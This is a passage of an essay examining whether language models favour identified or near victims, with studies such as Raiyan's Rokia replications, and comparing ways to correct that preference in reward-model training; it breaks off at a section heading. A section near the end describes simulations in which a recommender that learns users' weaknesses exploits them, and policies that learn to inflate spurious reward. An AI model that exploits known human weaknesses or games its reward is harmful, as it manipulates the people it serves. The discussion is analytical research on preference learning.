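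These arguments could at most justify some priority for people whose risk is concentrated, so they might support a small part of what psychologists have studied. In Small and Loewenstein's experiment, several people each had a chance of the gift before participants drew a number, and after the draw one person stood to receive all of it. Someone might think this strengthens the recipient's claim. But Stefánsson does not say that people reason this way, and suspects that their preference for identified people often comes from bad statistics or a bias towards the present.

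The arguments don't support giving more to Rokia on the basis of her picture or story. If two children were both certain to die without the same treatment, and the foundation had a photograph of only one, the arguments would give it no reason to choose that child.

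## What trained language models do

Most foundations would use an existing language model as their adviser. A company would have trained it first on a vast amount of human writing and then, usually, on people's comparisons of its answers. Either stage could have taught the model to favour the named child, so the foundation would have to test it to find out.

*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) reports the most extensive test of this kind. In March and April 2026, Raiyan ran the Rokia experiment and nine others on 16 models from nine developers and collected 51,955 usable answers.

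### Rokia again

In the basic experiment, each model was told that it had just earned $5 and could give any whole number of dollars to Save the Children. The money was imaginary. Some prompts described Rokia or a similar child, and others gave the statistics about hunger in four African countries. Raiyan reports an average gift of $4.06 to the child and $3.79 after the statistics, a gap of 0.22 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Lee and Feeley's correlation of .05 among people equals a d of about 0.10.

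The models differed widely, which the average doesn't show. Eight of the 16 gave significantly more to the child, two gave significantly more after the statistics, and two gave $5 every time. The table shows ten of the models.

| Model | Gift to the child | Gift after statistics | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
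| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 70B Base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

Raiyan thinks the models at the bottom prefer the utilitarian answer because of how their developers trained them, especially if they were trained to reason. But GPT-OSS-120B, which also reasons before it answers, is near the top. The difference for Claude Opus 4.6 is five cents, which looks bigger as an effect size (d) because the model's answers hardly varied.

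Several of these results are fragile. Two of them reversed with temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. GPT-5.2 gave more to the child at a temperature of zero (d = 0.44), but much more when given the statistics at 0.7 (d = −1.57). GPT-OSS-120B changed in the opposite direction, from −0.39 to 2.64. Kimi K2.5 has the largest effect in the table, but Raiyan's breakdown by temperature lists only 35 answers from it, compared with 130 from most models.

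There is also less evidence than the number of trials suggests. Raiyan used five versions of each text. At the higher temperature, all 13 models with a full set of 100 answers have averages that are exact multiples of 20 cents, as we would expect if each model gave the same answer every time it read the same version. If so, those 100 answers contain about as much information as ten. The appendix's averages for the whole experiment also imply a gap of about 17 cents, not 27. If we count each model once, the mean of the 16 effects is 0.37 with a margin of error of about 0.41, so the models may have no common tendency.

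Another problem with using a famous experiment is that the models have probably read about Rokia. When Raiyan asked them about the identified-victim effect, they described it correctly 94.5% of the time. In all the later experiments, the prompt also told the model that it was taking part in a behavioural economics study and should answer "as a person would". A model that favours Rokia under that instruction may just be reproducing the published result, which did not appear in the larger replications. The foundation wants advice, which is a different task from imitating a donor.

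### What a name does

The two Rokia texts differ in many ways besides identification. Another of Raiyan's experiments separates some of these differences by describing one child in six increasingly detailed versions. Adding that the child was seven years old raised the average gift by 38 cents, the largest change at any step. The average then fell to a low of $3.27 as the text added that she was a girl, was named Rokia and came from Bamako. A full story, which mentioned her two small braids and the younger brother she used to play with, raised it to $3.62. The models seem to have responded to the child's age and to the story, but not to the name on its own.

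Raiyan also adapted Kogut and Ritov's comparison of one sick child with eight.

| What the prompt said about the children | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| No personal details | $3.33 | $3.13 |
| A full story about each | $3.60 | $3.59 |

Identifying details raised gifts to the group of eight more than gifts to the single recipient, the opposite of the singularity effect. But the group never received more than the single recipient, and the models were as insensitive to number as Majumder's participants.

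The models gave less when the number of people in need was much larger, averaging $3.29 for one hungry child in Mali and $2.38 for three million. The descriptions may explain part of this drop, because only the single child was given a name and an age.

### Whether preference training enlarged the effect

Raiyan's boldest claim is that training on human preferences amplifies the bias. The main evidence is a comparison of two Meta models. Llama 3 70B Base was trained only to continue text, and Llama 3 70B Instruct is the same model after further training to follow instructions and give answers people like. The effect was 0.47 in the Base model and 1.38 in the Instruct model.

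The two models' effects are much closer in dollars. The base model gave 86 cents more to the child than it gave after reading the statistics, and the instruct model gave 99 cents more. The effect size d nearly tripled mainly because the instruct model's answers varied less, with a standard deviation of about 70 cents instead of $1.80. The $5 limit may have hidden a larger gap, since the instruct model gave the child the maximum every time. If so, the experiment couldn't measure it.

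Even a clear difference between base and instruct models would not show that preference training caused it. Developers usually turn a base model into an instruct model in several stages, which include training on written examples of good answers as well as on comparisons between answers. Raiyan acknowledges this and calls the base-instruct comparison suggestive. The smaller pair, Llama 3 8B, provides no useful evidence because its instruct version gave $5 in every case and its base version often failed to produce an answer in the required format. Raiyan nevertheless counts this pair as supporting evidence.

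### Changing the prompt

A foundation can't easily retrain a commercial model, but it can change the instructions it gives the model. Raiyan compared prompts that asked for no reasoning with three prompts that asked the model to think step by step about different things.

| What the model had to think about | Gift to the child | Gift after statistics | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such request | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
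| Impact, number of people helped, effective use of money | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| How the victims feel and live | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Lives saved per dollar, cost-effectiveness, total welfare | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

The ordinary request to think step by step, in the second row, more than doubled the gap. Raiyan suggests, without having analysed the reasoning, that each sympathetic sentence the model wrote made the next one more sympathetic. However, the prompt required the amount on the first line and the explanation on the last, so a model that complied would have written the amount before any visible reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the request drew attention to the impact of the gift. The text about Rokia included a promise that a gift would change her life, while the statistics came without one.

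Only the utilitarian prompt in the last row removed the gap, mainly by raising gifts after the statistics by 40 cents. This is the most useful of Raiyan's results for the foundation. The prompt nearly dictates the answer, but a foundation that has promised its donors to save as many children as it can may want that. The same instruction would be a bad default for an assistant that also advises the father about his savings. Raiyan did not test how it affects advice about relatives.

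Raiyan also recommends showing the cases side by side because this halved the effect. For a grant, it could increase the effect instead. Models that saw only one of the two texts gave $2.94 to Rokia and $2.78 to a general fund for the millions. When models had to divide $5 between the two, and could keep some, they gave $2.47 to Rokia and $1.28 to the fund, so the gap grew from 16 cents to $1.19. Kogut and Ritov's students showed no such preference when they saw both appeals, but they were comparing one child with seven, and a gift to seven children may look more useful than a gift to famine relief.

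Teaching the models about the effect widened the gap. With Small and colleagues' lesson in the prompt, gifts to the child did not change, but gifts in response to the statistics fell by 18 cents. This is nearly the opposite of the human result, in which the lesson lowered gifts to Rokia, though Raiyan describes it as a close replication. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, responded roughly as people had. A gap of 0.27 standard deviations remained even when the models were told outright that favouring identified victims is irrational and that they should put money where it does the most good.

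One manipulation had much the same effect on models as it had on people. Models that first answered questions about feelings gave the child $3.35, and models that first did sums gave her $2.84. The first task made much less difference to what models gave after seeing the statistics.

### Near and far

Raiyan's last experiment varied where the child lived. She was Emily from Appalachia, Katya from Moldova or Rokia from Mali, and in every case she was seven, badly underweight and in danger of dying. The models gave Emily $4.08 and Rokia $3.80. When the prompt contained only statistics about each region, they gave $2.88 for Appalachia and $2.80 for Mali. GPT-OSS-20B accounts for a good part of the gap between Emily and Rokia, since it gave Emily $4.53 and Rokia $2.76, while some other models gave $5 to every child.

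The prompt didn't specify where the imaginary participant lived, and a model has no home country, so calling Appalachia "near" is odd. The model may have answered as an American because so much of its training text comes from Americans, or something else may have led it to favour Emily.

Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025), in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, avoided this problem by telling four open models to answer as a member of a particular group, such as a white person or a person from Ukraine. Each model then rated how strongly the writers of 6,050 short personal accounts had felt an emotion, such as sadness after a string of job rejections. The prompt also gave each writer's race, nationality or religion.

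The models generally predicted stronger feelings when the writer belonged to the model's assigned group. For Llama 3.1 8B with the simplest prompt, the gap between racial groups was about 27 points on a 100-point scale. Across all prompts and types of group, the average gap was 2.11 standard deviations for that model and 0.13 for the larger Llama 3.1 70B. The larger model sometimes showed the reverse pattern for religion. Stricter instructions to stay in character widened the gap in the smaller model.

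Hou and colleagues had the models predict feelings but did not ask them to help anyone. Some of the differences also look more like hostility than partiality. Among the nationalities, Llama 3.1 8B gave its lowest ratings when it answered as a person from Palestine about a person from Israel. An assistant designed to share its user's special concern for her own people could also end up sharing their hostility toward others.

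### What people do and what the models recommend

Models can predict that people will favour those close to them without recommending that they do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on scenarios in which somebody witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crimes ranged from shoving someone in a hallway to beating a person until bones broke. For each case, the models judged whether it is right to report the crime, predicted whether people do report it, and answered the question "Do you report it in that situation?"

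The models' answers favoured reporting more than 90% of the time on the first and third questions, but only about half the time on the second. Predicted reporting fell sharply as the culprit became closer to the witness, and the explanations used words such as "loyalty" and "betraying" more often. Closeness reduced reporting much less on the other two questions. So the models had learned that people protect their friends and families, but this mostly did not affect their answers about what to do.

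It is unclear how accurate the prediction is. Kim and colleagues compared the models' answers with those of four annotators on 80 scenarios and found close agreement, but the annotators judged whether somebody should report the crime, not whether people would. Shielding a criminal is also a hard case for partiality. Someone can think a mother should put her son first in most things but should still report him for a serious assault. So these answers don't show that the models would tell the father to weigh his daughter's fees against every other child's needs.

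Kim and colleagues suspect that the later stages of training push models towards idealised answers. They compared four versions of OLMo, an open model. Depending on the version, its own decisions favoured reporting 53% to 99% of the time, and its predictions of what people would do favoured it 11% to 78% of the time. All four versions had gone through the later stages of training, so the comparison can't show what those stages added.

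The difference between the second and third questions also matters for Raiyan's results. A prompt that tells a model to answer as a person would is closer to the question about what people do. The same model might favour Rokia when given that prompt but treat her like anyone else when a foundation asks it for a recommendation.

### Agreement with impartial principles

Researchers can also ask a model directly whether it accepts impartiality. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) uses the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire psychologists developed for people. Five of its statements concern impartial beneficence, the view that we should promote everyone's good equally, even at our own expense. One is that it is wrong to keep money we don't really need if we could donate it to causes that would do a great deal of good. Respondents rate their agreement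 from 1 to 7, and a sample of 282 people averaged 3.65.

Among 15 models from 2023 and 2024, scores for impartial beneficence ranged from 3.13 for Claude 3 Opus to 6.14 for Google's small Gemma model. GPT-4 scored 3.64, almost exactly the human average. Llama 3 scored 5.49 in its 8B version and 4.01 in its 70B version. Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models strongly endorse impartial beneficence, but the highest scores came mainly from small models. Google's Gemini Pro scored 5.82 in version 1.0 and 3.15 in version 1.5, so a foundation that upgraded the model it used for advice could have moved from above the human average to below it without noticing.

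A model can agree with a general statement without giving anything up, and the scale has no items about named victims or relatives. A model's answers are therefore weak evidence about how it would treat the nine children.

### The price of a life in different countries

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to infer models' values from many small choices instead. They showed a model two descriptions of the world, asked which it would prefer, and repeated this for thousands of pairs with the order of the options reversed. They then fitted a utility score to each outcome. For quantities such as lives saved in a country, they fitted a curve:

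U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of lives, and a and b are constants for each country. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of lives at which the utilities are equal. If a is 1 for both Japan and the United States and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, one Japanese life has the same utility as about ten American lives, because ln(10) is about 2.3.

Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, traded lives in different countries at a rate of roughly ten to one. It ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. The model clearly did not show equal concern, but it didn't favour compatriots either, at least if Americans count as the compatriots of an American company's model. When asked directly, the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

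The logarithm makes such rates sensitive to small errors. If the difference in b were 1.6, the rate would be five to one. The curve also implies that going from one life to ten adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 10,000. This is another form of the indifference to number in Raiyan's experiments.

Mazeika and colleagues checked that the utilities held across changes of wording, language and layout, and treated them as stable values of the model. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they also hold when the task changes. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices, either with no task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. One part covered 50 outcomes, including deaths averted and years of life added in seven regions of the world.

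The broad order of the outcomes was similar across contexts. The average correlation between the rankings in two contexts was .96, since saving a life ranks above receiving money whatever the model is writing. But about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and for the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. For the human-life outcomes, the correlation between rankings fell to .42 between two of the contexts for Alibaba's Qwen model, but stayed at .96 or above for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

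We can't apply the factor of 2.47 to the ten-to-one rate for GPT-4o, because Trhlik and colleagues did not test that model and their ratio compares the utilities of two outcomes, whereas Mazeika and colleagues compared numbers of lives. The results from Trhlik and colleagues still give reason to doubt that the ten-to-one rate is a fixed feature of GPT-4o, since it came from prompts that set no task. In a separate experiment on questions such as which country has better "vibes", all five models leaned further towards richer countries than their average when the prompt set no task, and further towards poorer countries than their average when writing a video script. Rewording the prompts or changing the temperature had much smaller effects.

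Trhlik and colleagues could not tell whether the models' preferences had changed or only their predictions of what the user wanted. This makes little difference to the foundation, since it receives the same advice either way.

### Whether training has produced one stance

Trained language models do not consistently reproduce people's favouring of either near or identified people. Some models favoured Rokia, a single named child, while others favoured the millions in need, and two of the 16 switched when the temperature setting changed. Models that recommended reporting a brother to the police also predicted that people would protect him. Raiyan warns that successor models may behave differently, and the evidence gives no reason to expect them to converge on people's judgements. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested 52 models on dilemmas about self-driving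 cars and found that updates did not necessarily bring a model closer to human answers.

A sceptic could even doubt that many of these tests measure moral preferences. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that merely relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgements, and concluded that earlier findings could not be upheld. This objection is weaker against Mazeika's and Trhlik's studies, which reversed the order of the options and tested other wordings. It is stronger against Raiyan's, whose results depend mostly on a few versions of each text.

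Omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting, does seem to be widespread in language models, and it is unrelated to names or closeness. In the first study in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) put 22 realistic dilemmas to GPT-4, Llama 3, Claude 3 and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the greater good, but they also had a stronger omission bias. Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the question changed from whether to do something to whether to refrain from it.

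Either bias could decide the grant. A model with a strong omission bias will tend to leave the money with whichever option the file says it is already set aside for, the named child or the prevention programme. A model biased towards "no" might advise against moving the money to the programme and, if somebody rephrased the question, against keeping it for the child. A foundation that saw only one of these answers could easily mistake it for a view about identified victims.

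The evidence that training caused these biases is better than Raiyan's evidence about identification. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and concluded that fine-tuning probably causes both biases. People may not share them in ordinary life. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models showed both in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, and the human participants showed neither.

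Large models agree more when the options are side by side and the numbers are clearly stated. In the self-driving car dilemmas, the larger models, like people, preferred to save more lives. This suggests that a large model would probably recommend saving the eight if the foundation described both options in one prompt and stated how many children each would save. Raiyan's models favoured Rokia over the millions in a direct comparison, but their prompt didn't include the number of people a gift to the fund would save.

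None of these studies asked a model to choose between one named child and a stated number of unidentified children at the same cost. The foundation could run that test in an afternoon. It would need to consult the adviser in its normal role, with and without the child's name and photograph, with each option as the default, and with the question worded both ways.

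## Ways to correct the preference during training

Suppose the foundation runs this test, finds that its adviser recommends the named child mainly because of her photograph, and decides that a photograph is no reason to save one child rather than eight. It can put that in the adviser's instructions, but other users of the same model would still get the old advice. The model's developer could instead change the training in several ways, all of which require somebody to say which influences on the raters are errors.

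### Giving suspect choices less weight

Horter and colleagues let the rationality parameter β vary from one choice to the next. A language model, acting as a judge, reads the prompt, the answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. That choice then gets its own β:

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

When D equals the threshold θ, β is 0.5. It rises towards 1 for choices that look sound and falls towards 0 for choices that look biased, and k controls how sharply it changes. In the larger of the two tests, θ was 0.40 and k was 30, which makes the change abrupt. A choice with a 33% estimated probability of bias gets a β of about 0.9, and one with 47% gets about 0.1.

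Horter and colleagues simulated raters' choices instead of collecting them from people. They used two collections of questions that researchers had designed to provoke known biases. The smaller has 205 questions on eight biases, including the conjunction fallacy, in which people think a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. The larger, from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), has 30,000 tests of 30 biases. For each question, Horter and colleagues kept one answer that matched the answer key and one that showed the bias. The simulated raters chose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one.

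They trained a reward model on these choices, used it to train a small language model, and counted how often that model's answers matched the key. On the larger collection, the language model was right 42.4% of the time before this training. With β fixed at 1, it learned the majority's errors almost perfectly, and its accuracy fell to 1.8%. With a separate β for each choice, its accuracy rose to 67.6%.

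| Biased choices for each correct one | Accuracy with β fixed at 1 | Accuracy with β set for each choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Accuracy on the smaller collection was 49.2%, compared to about 10% with a fixed β. That test had only 21 questions, and the improvement over the untrained model was not significant.

The method depends heavily on how well the judge can spot the bias. Accuracy was over 80 points higher than with a fixed β for the 21 kinds of bias where the judge picked out the biased answer more than 85% of the time. The gain was one point at most for the four kinds where the judge was close to guessing.

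The judge must also assess the answer, not just the situation. In one variation, Horter and colleagues lowered β for every choice on a question likely to provoke bias, whichever answer was chosen, and accuracy dropped back to 9%. In the grant case, a judge couldn't just flag every file that contains a photograph. It would have to treat choosing the child as the biased answer, which is the point in dispute.

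### How the weights can reverse a majority

Suppose 100 raters compare the two drafts and 75 prefer the one that funds the named child. If every choice counts equally, the best-fitting score gap is ln(75/25), or +1.10 in the child's favour. Now suppose the judge suspects the 75, so that their choices get a β of 0.1 while the other 25 get 0.9. The best-fitting gap x is where the pull from the two groups balances:

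75 × 0.1 / (1 + e^(0.1x)) = 25 × 0.9 / (1 + e^(−0.9x))

The solution is about −1.68, so the reward model now favours the eight by more than it used to favour the child.

| β for the 75 who chose the child | β for the 25 who chose the eight | Score gap in the child's favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −1.68 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | +4.20 |

The raters are the same in every row, and the sign depends only on whether 75 times the first β is larger than 25 times the second. In the last row, the judge takes the opposite view and suspects the 25, perhaps of being swayed by a big number.

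If all 100 raters choose the child, no positive β can reverse the sign, because no rater chose the eight. The method can promote a minority's view but can't detect an error that everyone makes. The result of −1.68 also depends entirely on the choices of 25 people, some of whom may have chosen the eight for bad reasons.

Other ways of weighting raters could have the opposite effect. *Relatively Rational*, a 2024 workshop paper by Yamagata and colleagues, estimates each rater's reliability while estimating the scores, without using a judge. It assumes that the raters share the same values, so a rater who regularly disagrees with the rest will tend to look unreliable. Over many similar grants, this method would probably reduce the weight of the 25.

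### Where the right answers come from

Horter and colleagues' tests show that their method can correct errors with a known right answer, such as the conjunction fallacy, where probability theory rules out there being more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. Nothing comparable establishes whether an identified child has a stronger claim to help than an unidentified one, so the tests don't show what the method would do to unequal concern.

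In the larger test, Horter and colleagues used the answer key to set up the system as well as to mark the final answers. They used 20 marked examples of each bias to find the biases that the judge systematically got wrong, and reversed its verdicts on those. They also chose k and θ to separate correct choices from biased ones. They write that the system learned to avoid biases without "privileged information about the bias", which seems too generous. In the smaller test, they set θ at the median of the judge's estimates. This needs no key, but it puts about half of all the answers above the threshold no matter how few are biased.

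The tests did include one kind of unequal concern, in-group bias, but their designers had already decided that it was an error. Horter and colleagues left out stereotyping because it is a social bias, but kept in-group bias. Malberg and colleagues ask a model which of two people should get a reward, telling it first that it belongs to the first person's group and then that it belongs to the second person's. They count it as bias if the model chooses the member of its own group both times. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) likewise defines the correct response to in-group bias as treating everyone equally.

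That answer is reasonable for Malberg and colleagues' scenarios because they are all about managers, whose role requires impartiality. But a judge that applied the same standard everywhere would also flag the father who puts his daughter's fees first.

Without an answer key, the designers would rely on the judge's own leanings. The models in Raiyan's Rokia experiment, any of which could serve as a judge, ranged from strongly favouring the child to favouring the millions. Nearly all of them could describe the identified-victim effect, so a judge might flag a choice only because psychologists call it a bias. In 2024, Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of the models. They decided not to let language models check their questions because such judges were inconsistent and biased.

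Horter and colleagues acknowledge that reinterpreting people's choices risks paternalism, but say they do it only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. The identified-victim effect would once have seemed to meet that standard, but it mostly did not appear in the larger experiments, and no experiment could show that it is irrational.

### What earlier work found about wrong models of error

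Lowering β treats a rater who was swayed by a photograph as if she had been careless. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan tested that kind of substitution on simulated people with various biases. In one example, a person walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a bigger one. A system that assumes her choices are slightly random concludes that she values the two rewards about equally. Across their simulations, treating a systematic bias as randomness could be worse than ignoring the person's behaviour and keeping the system's initial guess.

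Chan and colleagues also found that a system often did much better when its model included the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength. This suggests that designers who are sure photographs sway raters should model a bias towards photographs, even if they don't know its exact size. The study used simulated people because nobody can look up what a real person wants to check whether an inference is right. Designers who try to correct a reward model face the same difficulty.

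Hong and Bhatia were more optimistic the following year. Their main theorem limits how far the inferred reward can be from the true one:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the assumed and the actual behaviour

The divergence measures how badly the model of people predicts their choices given what they really want. The constant c is larger when choices respond more sharply to changes in the reward. The theorem requires, roughly, that making an option more rewarding never makes people choose it less. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, improving the chocolate shouldn't make her switch to vanilla.

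Hong and her co-authors also tested real people, by having ten volunteers land a simulated spacecraft. The volunteers tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the model of the volunteers came closer to how they really flew, its estimate of where they were trying to land improved.

This is only partly reassuring. Hong and Bhatia assumed that the data could in principle identify one true reward, which sets aside underdetermination. A limit on the size of an error also matters less when a moderate error changes who is saved. In the earlier example, a photograph added 1.85 to a true gap of −1.0, which was enough to reverse the advice.

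Skalse and Abate (2024) extended earlier results on the ambiguity and put them in the same framework as the study of wrong models. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar (2025) studied a source of error that designers can more easily correct. Raters' preferences depended on what they believed the AI system being trained could do, and simple interventions changed those beliefs. Raters' beliefs about the foundation's programme may matter in the same way. If some raters choose the child because they doubt that the programme will save eight, showing them the evidence is better than reducing their β.

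### The danger of a system that knows people's weaknesses

A reward model that separates values from errors contains a description of the errors. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that this description can be more dangerous than knowledge of the values. They simulated a system that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Every video has five features that match the user's preferences to some degree, and five that exploit weaknesses, such as cliff-hangers. The chance that the user finishes the video is

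e^(−(distance from the user's preferences)² − (distance from the user's weaknesses)²)

Only a video's match with the user's preferences makes it worth watching. A system that knew everything about the user got about 77% of its videos watched, but left users worse off than if they had done something else, averaging −2.4 on Gorman and Armstrong's scale. A system that chose the video each user would like best got only 46% watched but left users better off, at about +3. Among the systems that aimed to get videos watched and began with partial knowledge, the one that started out knowing users' preferences did the least harm, but it became more harmful as it learned their weaknesses.

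The harm in this simulation comes from the goal as well as the knowledge, since a system designed for users' enjoyment would have no reason to exploit cliff-hangers. Gorman and Armstrong worry that developers may have to give a system knowledge of people's errors before they have finished correcting its goals. An estimate of how much a photograph sways raters would help a developer remove the photograph's influence, but a fundraiser could also use it to choose which child's face to put on an appeal.

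Such exploitation can happen without anyone intending it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the learned reward into a true part and a spurious part, and shows that training a policy to raise the total can increase the spurious part. If the reward model gives extra points for emotionally moving details, the adviser may learn to include more of them when describing any child it recommends. This is a reason to correct the reward model before training the policy.

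### Other methods of correction

Designers could also estimate the photograph's effect and subtract it, train the reward model to ignore the photograph, change what raters see, or write down what should count.

| Method | What it assumes | What it might wrongly remove |
|---|---|---|
| Lower β for suspect choices | A judge can tell which answer is biased, and some raters chose the other | The votes of people who favour the child after careful thought |
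| A salience term in the choice model | Designers can measure the effect of identification, and none of it reflects a value | Other reasons that come with identification, such as the certainty that the child will die |
| Paired examples that differ only in identifying details | The details can change while everything relevant stays the same | Facts that the details convey, such as that she is the user's daughter |
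| Side-by-side elicitation | People judge better when they see what each option gives up | Reasons that are hard to show in a comparison, such as a shared history |
| Written principles | Designers already know what should count | Exceptions that the designers forgot |

To add a salience term, developers would show some raters the file with the child's name and photograph and others the same file without them. Suppose 75% of the first group choose the child and 45% of the second. The score gaps are +1.10 and −0.20, so identification adds 1.30. The developers would include this term when they fit the reward model and leave it out when they train the policy, which would favour the eight. Unlike a lower β, a salience term can overrule a majority without relying on the minority to outvote it. If identification has almost no effect, a large enough experiment would give an estimate close to zero,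 so the term would do little damage.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) makes a similar correction for style. It measures features such as the number of characters and paragraphs in an answer, and adjusts the reward model as the model scores that answer. Few people think an answer is better just for being longer, so correcting for length removes little that people value. The effect of identification is harder to isolate. If developers estimated it by comparing sick children who have files with future patients who don't, the estimate would also include the effect of the difference between certain death and a small risk, which some philosophers think matters. A single estimate would also be wrong if the effect of identification depends on distance, as it seemed to in the Israeli experiments.

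Paired examples avoid some of this. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a version in which developers keep the answer that people preferred, rewrite the rejected one to include a suspected cue, and train the reward model to still prefer the first. For the grant, they could take cases where raters chose the programme, add a photograph to the child's draft and keep the raters' choice. But this would not correct the cases where a photograph had already led raters to choose the child.

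It seems better for developers to write two drafts about the same child, one with her name and photograph and one without, and train the reward model to score them equally. In both drafts she is equally ill and somebody has already selected her, so training on the pair removes only the influence of how she is described. The same technique would do harm if developers replaced "my daughter" with "a child", because that would also remove the father's reason for favouring her.

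Developers must also be able to find the cue. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) notes that labels for misleading features are often hard to obtain. A photograph is easy to detect, but it is harder to judge how moving a paragraph is. Deleting suspect choices is simpler than rewriting them but may do more harm to the model. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tested deletion on about 72,000 comparisons, to which the researchers had added a small share that wrongly rewarded bold text or lists. Deletion removed only part of the bias, and the reward model became substantially worse at judging answers in general.

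Side-by-side elicitation, in which raters compare the options directly, changes the evidence instead of reinterpreting it. Raters who compare two drafts may not be comparing the two options, because a draft about the child may never mention the programme. Developers could require both drafts to state how many children each option would save. If raters then behaved like Erlandsson's participants, most would choose to save the eight children, leaving little of the preference to correct.

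Designers could go further and train the raters. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) studied whether designers can lead people to express their preferences the way a chosen model assumes. Showing raters the number of lives at stake seems fair, since it gives them a fact they need. But if designers taught raters to choose whichever option saves more lives, the designers would be settling the moral question in advance and then reporting the answer as the raters' own.

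With written principles, the designers take responsibility for that answer. They could have a language model compare drafts by the rule "give no weight to a name or photograph", and train on its verdicts. Anyone who disagrees can read the rule and object, which is much harder with a value of θ. But a rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour. Raiyan's models still favoured Rokia somewhat when the prompt described such favouritism as irrational. The wording also matters, because "count every person equally" would apply to the father as well as the foundation.

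A narrow written rule and paired examples that enforce it seem the best combination for the foundation. They target the name and photograph directly, without affecting any reason raters have for helping a child who is certain to die. Side-by-side elicitation is worth adding because it takes few resources. Lowering β seems least suitable because it requires a judge who already holds the view the designers want the system to learn.

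### When correction lowers concern for everyone

An AI system trained to correct this preference could end up treating everyone equally by caring less about the identified child, as people did after reading Small and colleagues' lesson about this preference.

This can't happen if the only options are the child and the eight, because a lower score for one draft has the same effect as a higher score for the other. It can happen as soon as there is a third option. Suppose the foundation could also keep the money in reserve, and the reward model scores the drafts like this:

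| Draft | Before correction | After taking 1.30 from the child | After adding 1.30 to the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the child | 1.10 | −0.20 | 1.10 |
| Keep the money in reserve | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Fund the programme | 0 | 0 | 1.30 |

Both corrections change the gap between the child and the programme by the same amount, but the first leads the adviser to recommend saving nobody. Comparisons between the child and the programme can't show which correction is right, so developers would also need raters to compare each option with keeping the money. Even then, the right correction depends on why the photograph influenced raters. It may have exaggerated the child's need, or it may have shown them how serious the need was, in which case they were undervaluing the eight.

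If the second explanation is right, designers should try to make the eight more vivid to the raters. They could use stories of children saved by similar programmes, though there is little evidence that such methods work. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026), a study of how data visualisations affect feelings, reports that charts that show people as human figures have at best a small effect on helping. It also cites a finding that victims attract more donations when they seem to form one unit, such as a family, than when they appear as separate individuals. Similar findings have replicated poorly, so designers should test this one on raters before relying on it.

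The foundation can prevent the worst outcome by requiring its adviser to award the whole grant. That rule can't apply to an assistant that advises private donors, because a donor can always keep the money. The assistant's developers should compare the total it recommends giving before and after the correction, as well as how it divides the money.

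## Ways to preserve partial concern in a system that serves many people

After removing the photograph's influence, the developers still have to decide how their model should treat the father's preference for his daughter. If they think he is entitled to put her first and want the model to respect that, leaving the raters' choices uncorrected won't achieve it. A shared reward model can learn whom most raters favour without learning that each person is entitled to favour the people close to them.

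### What pooling does to loyalty

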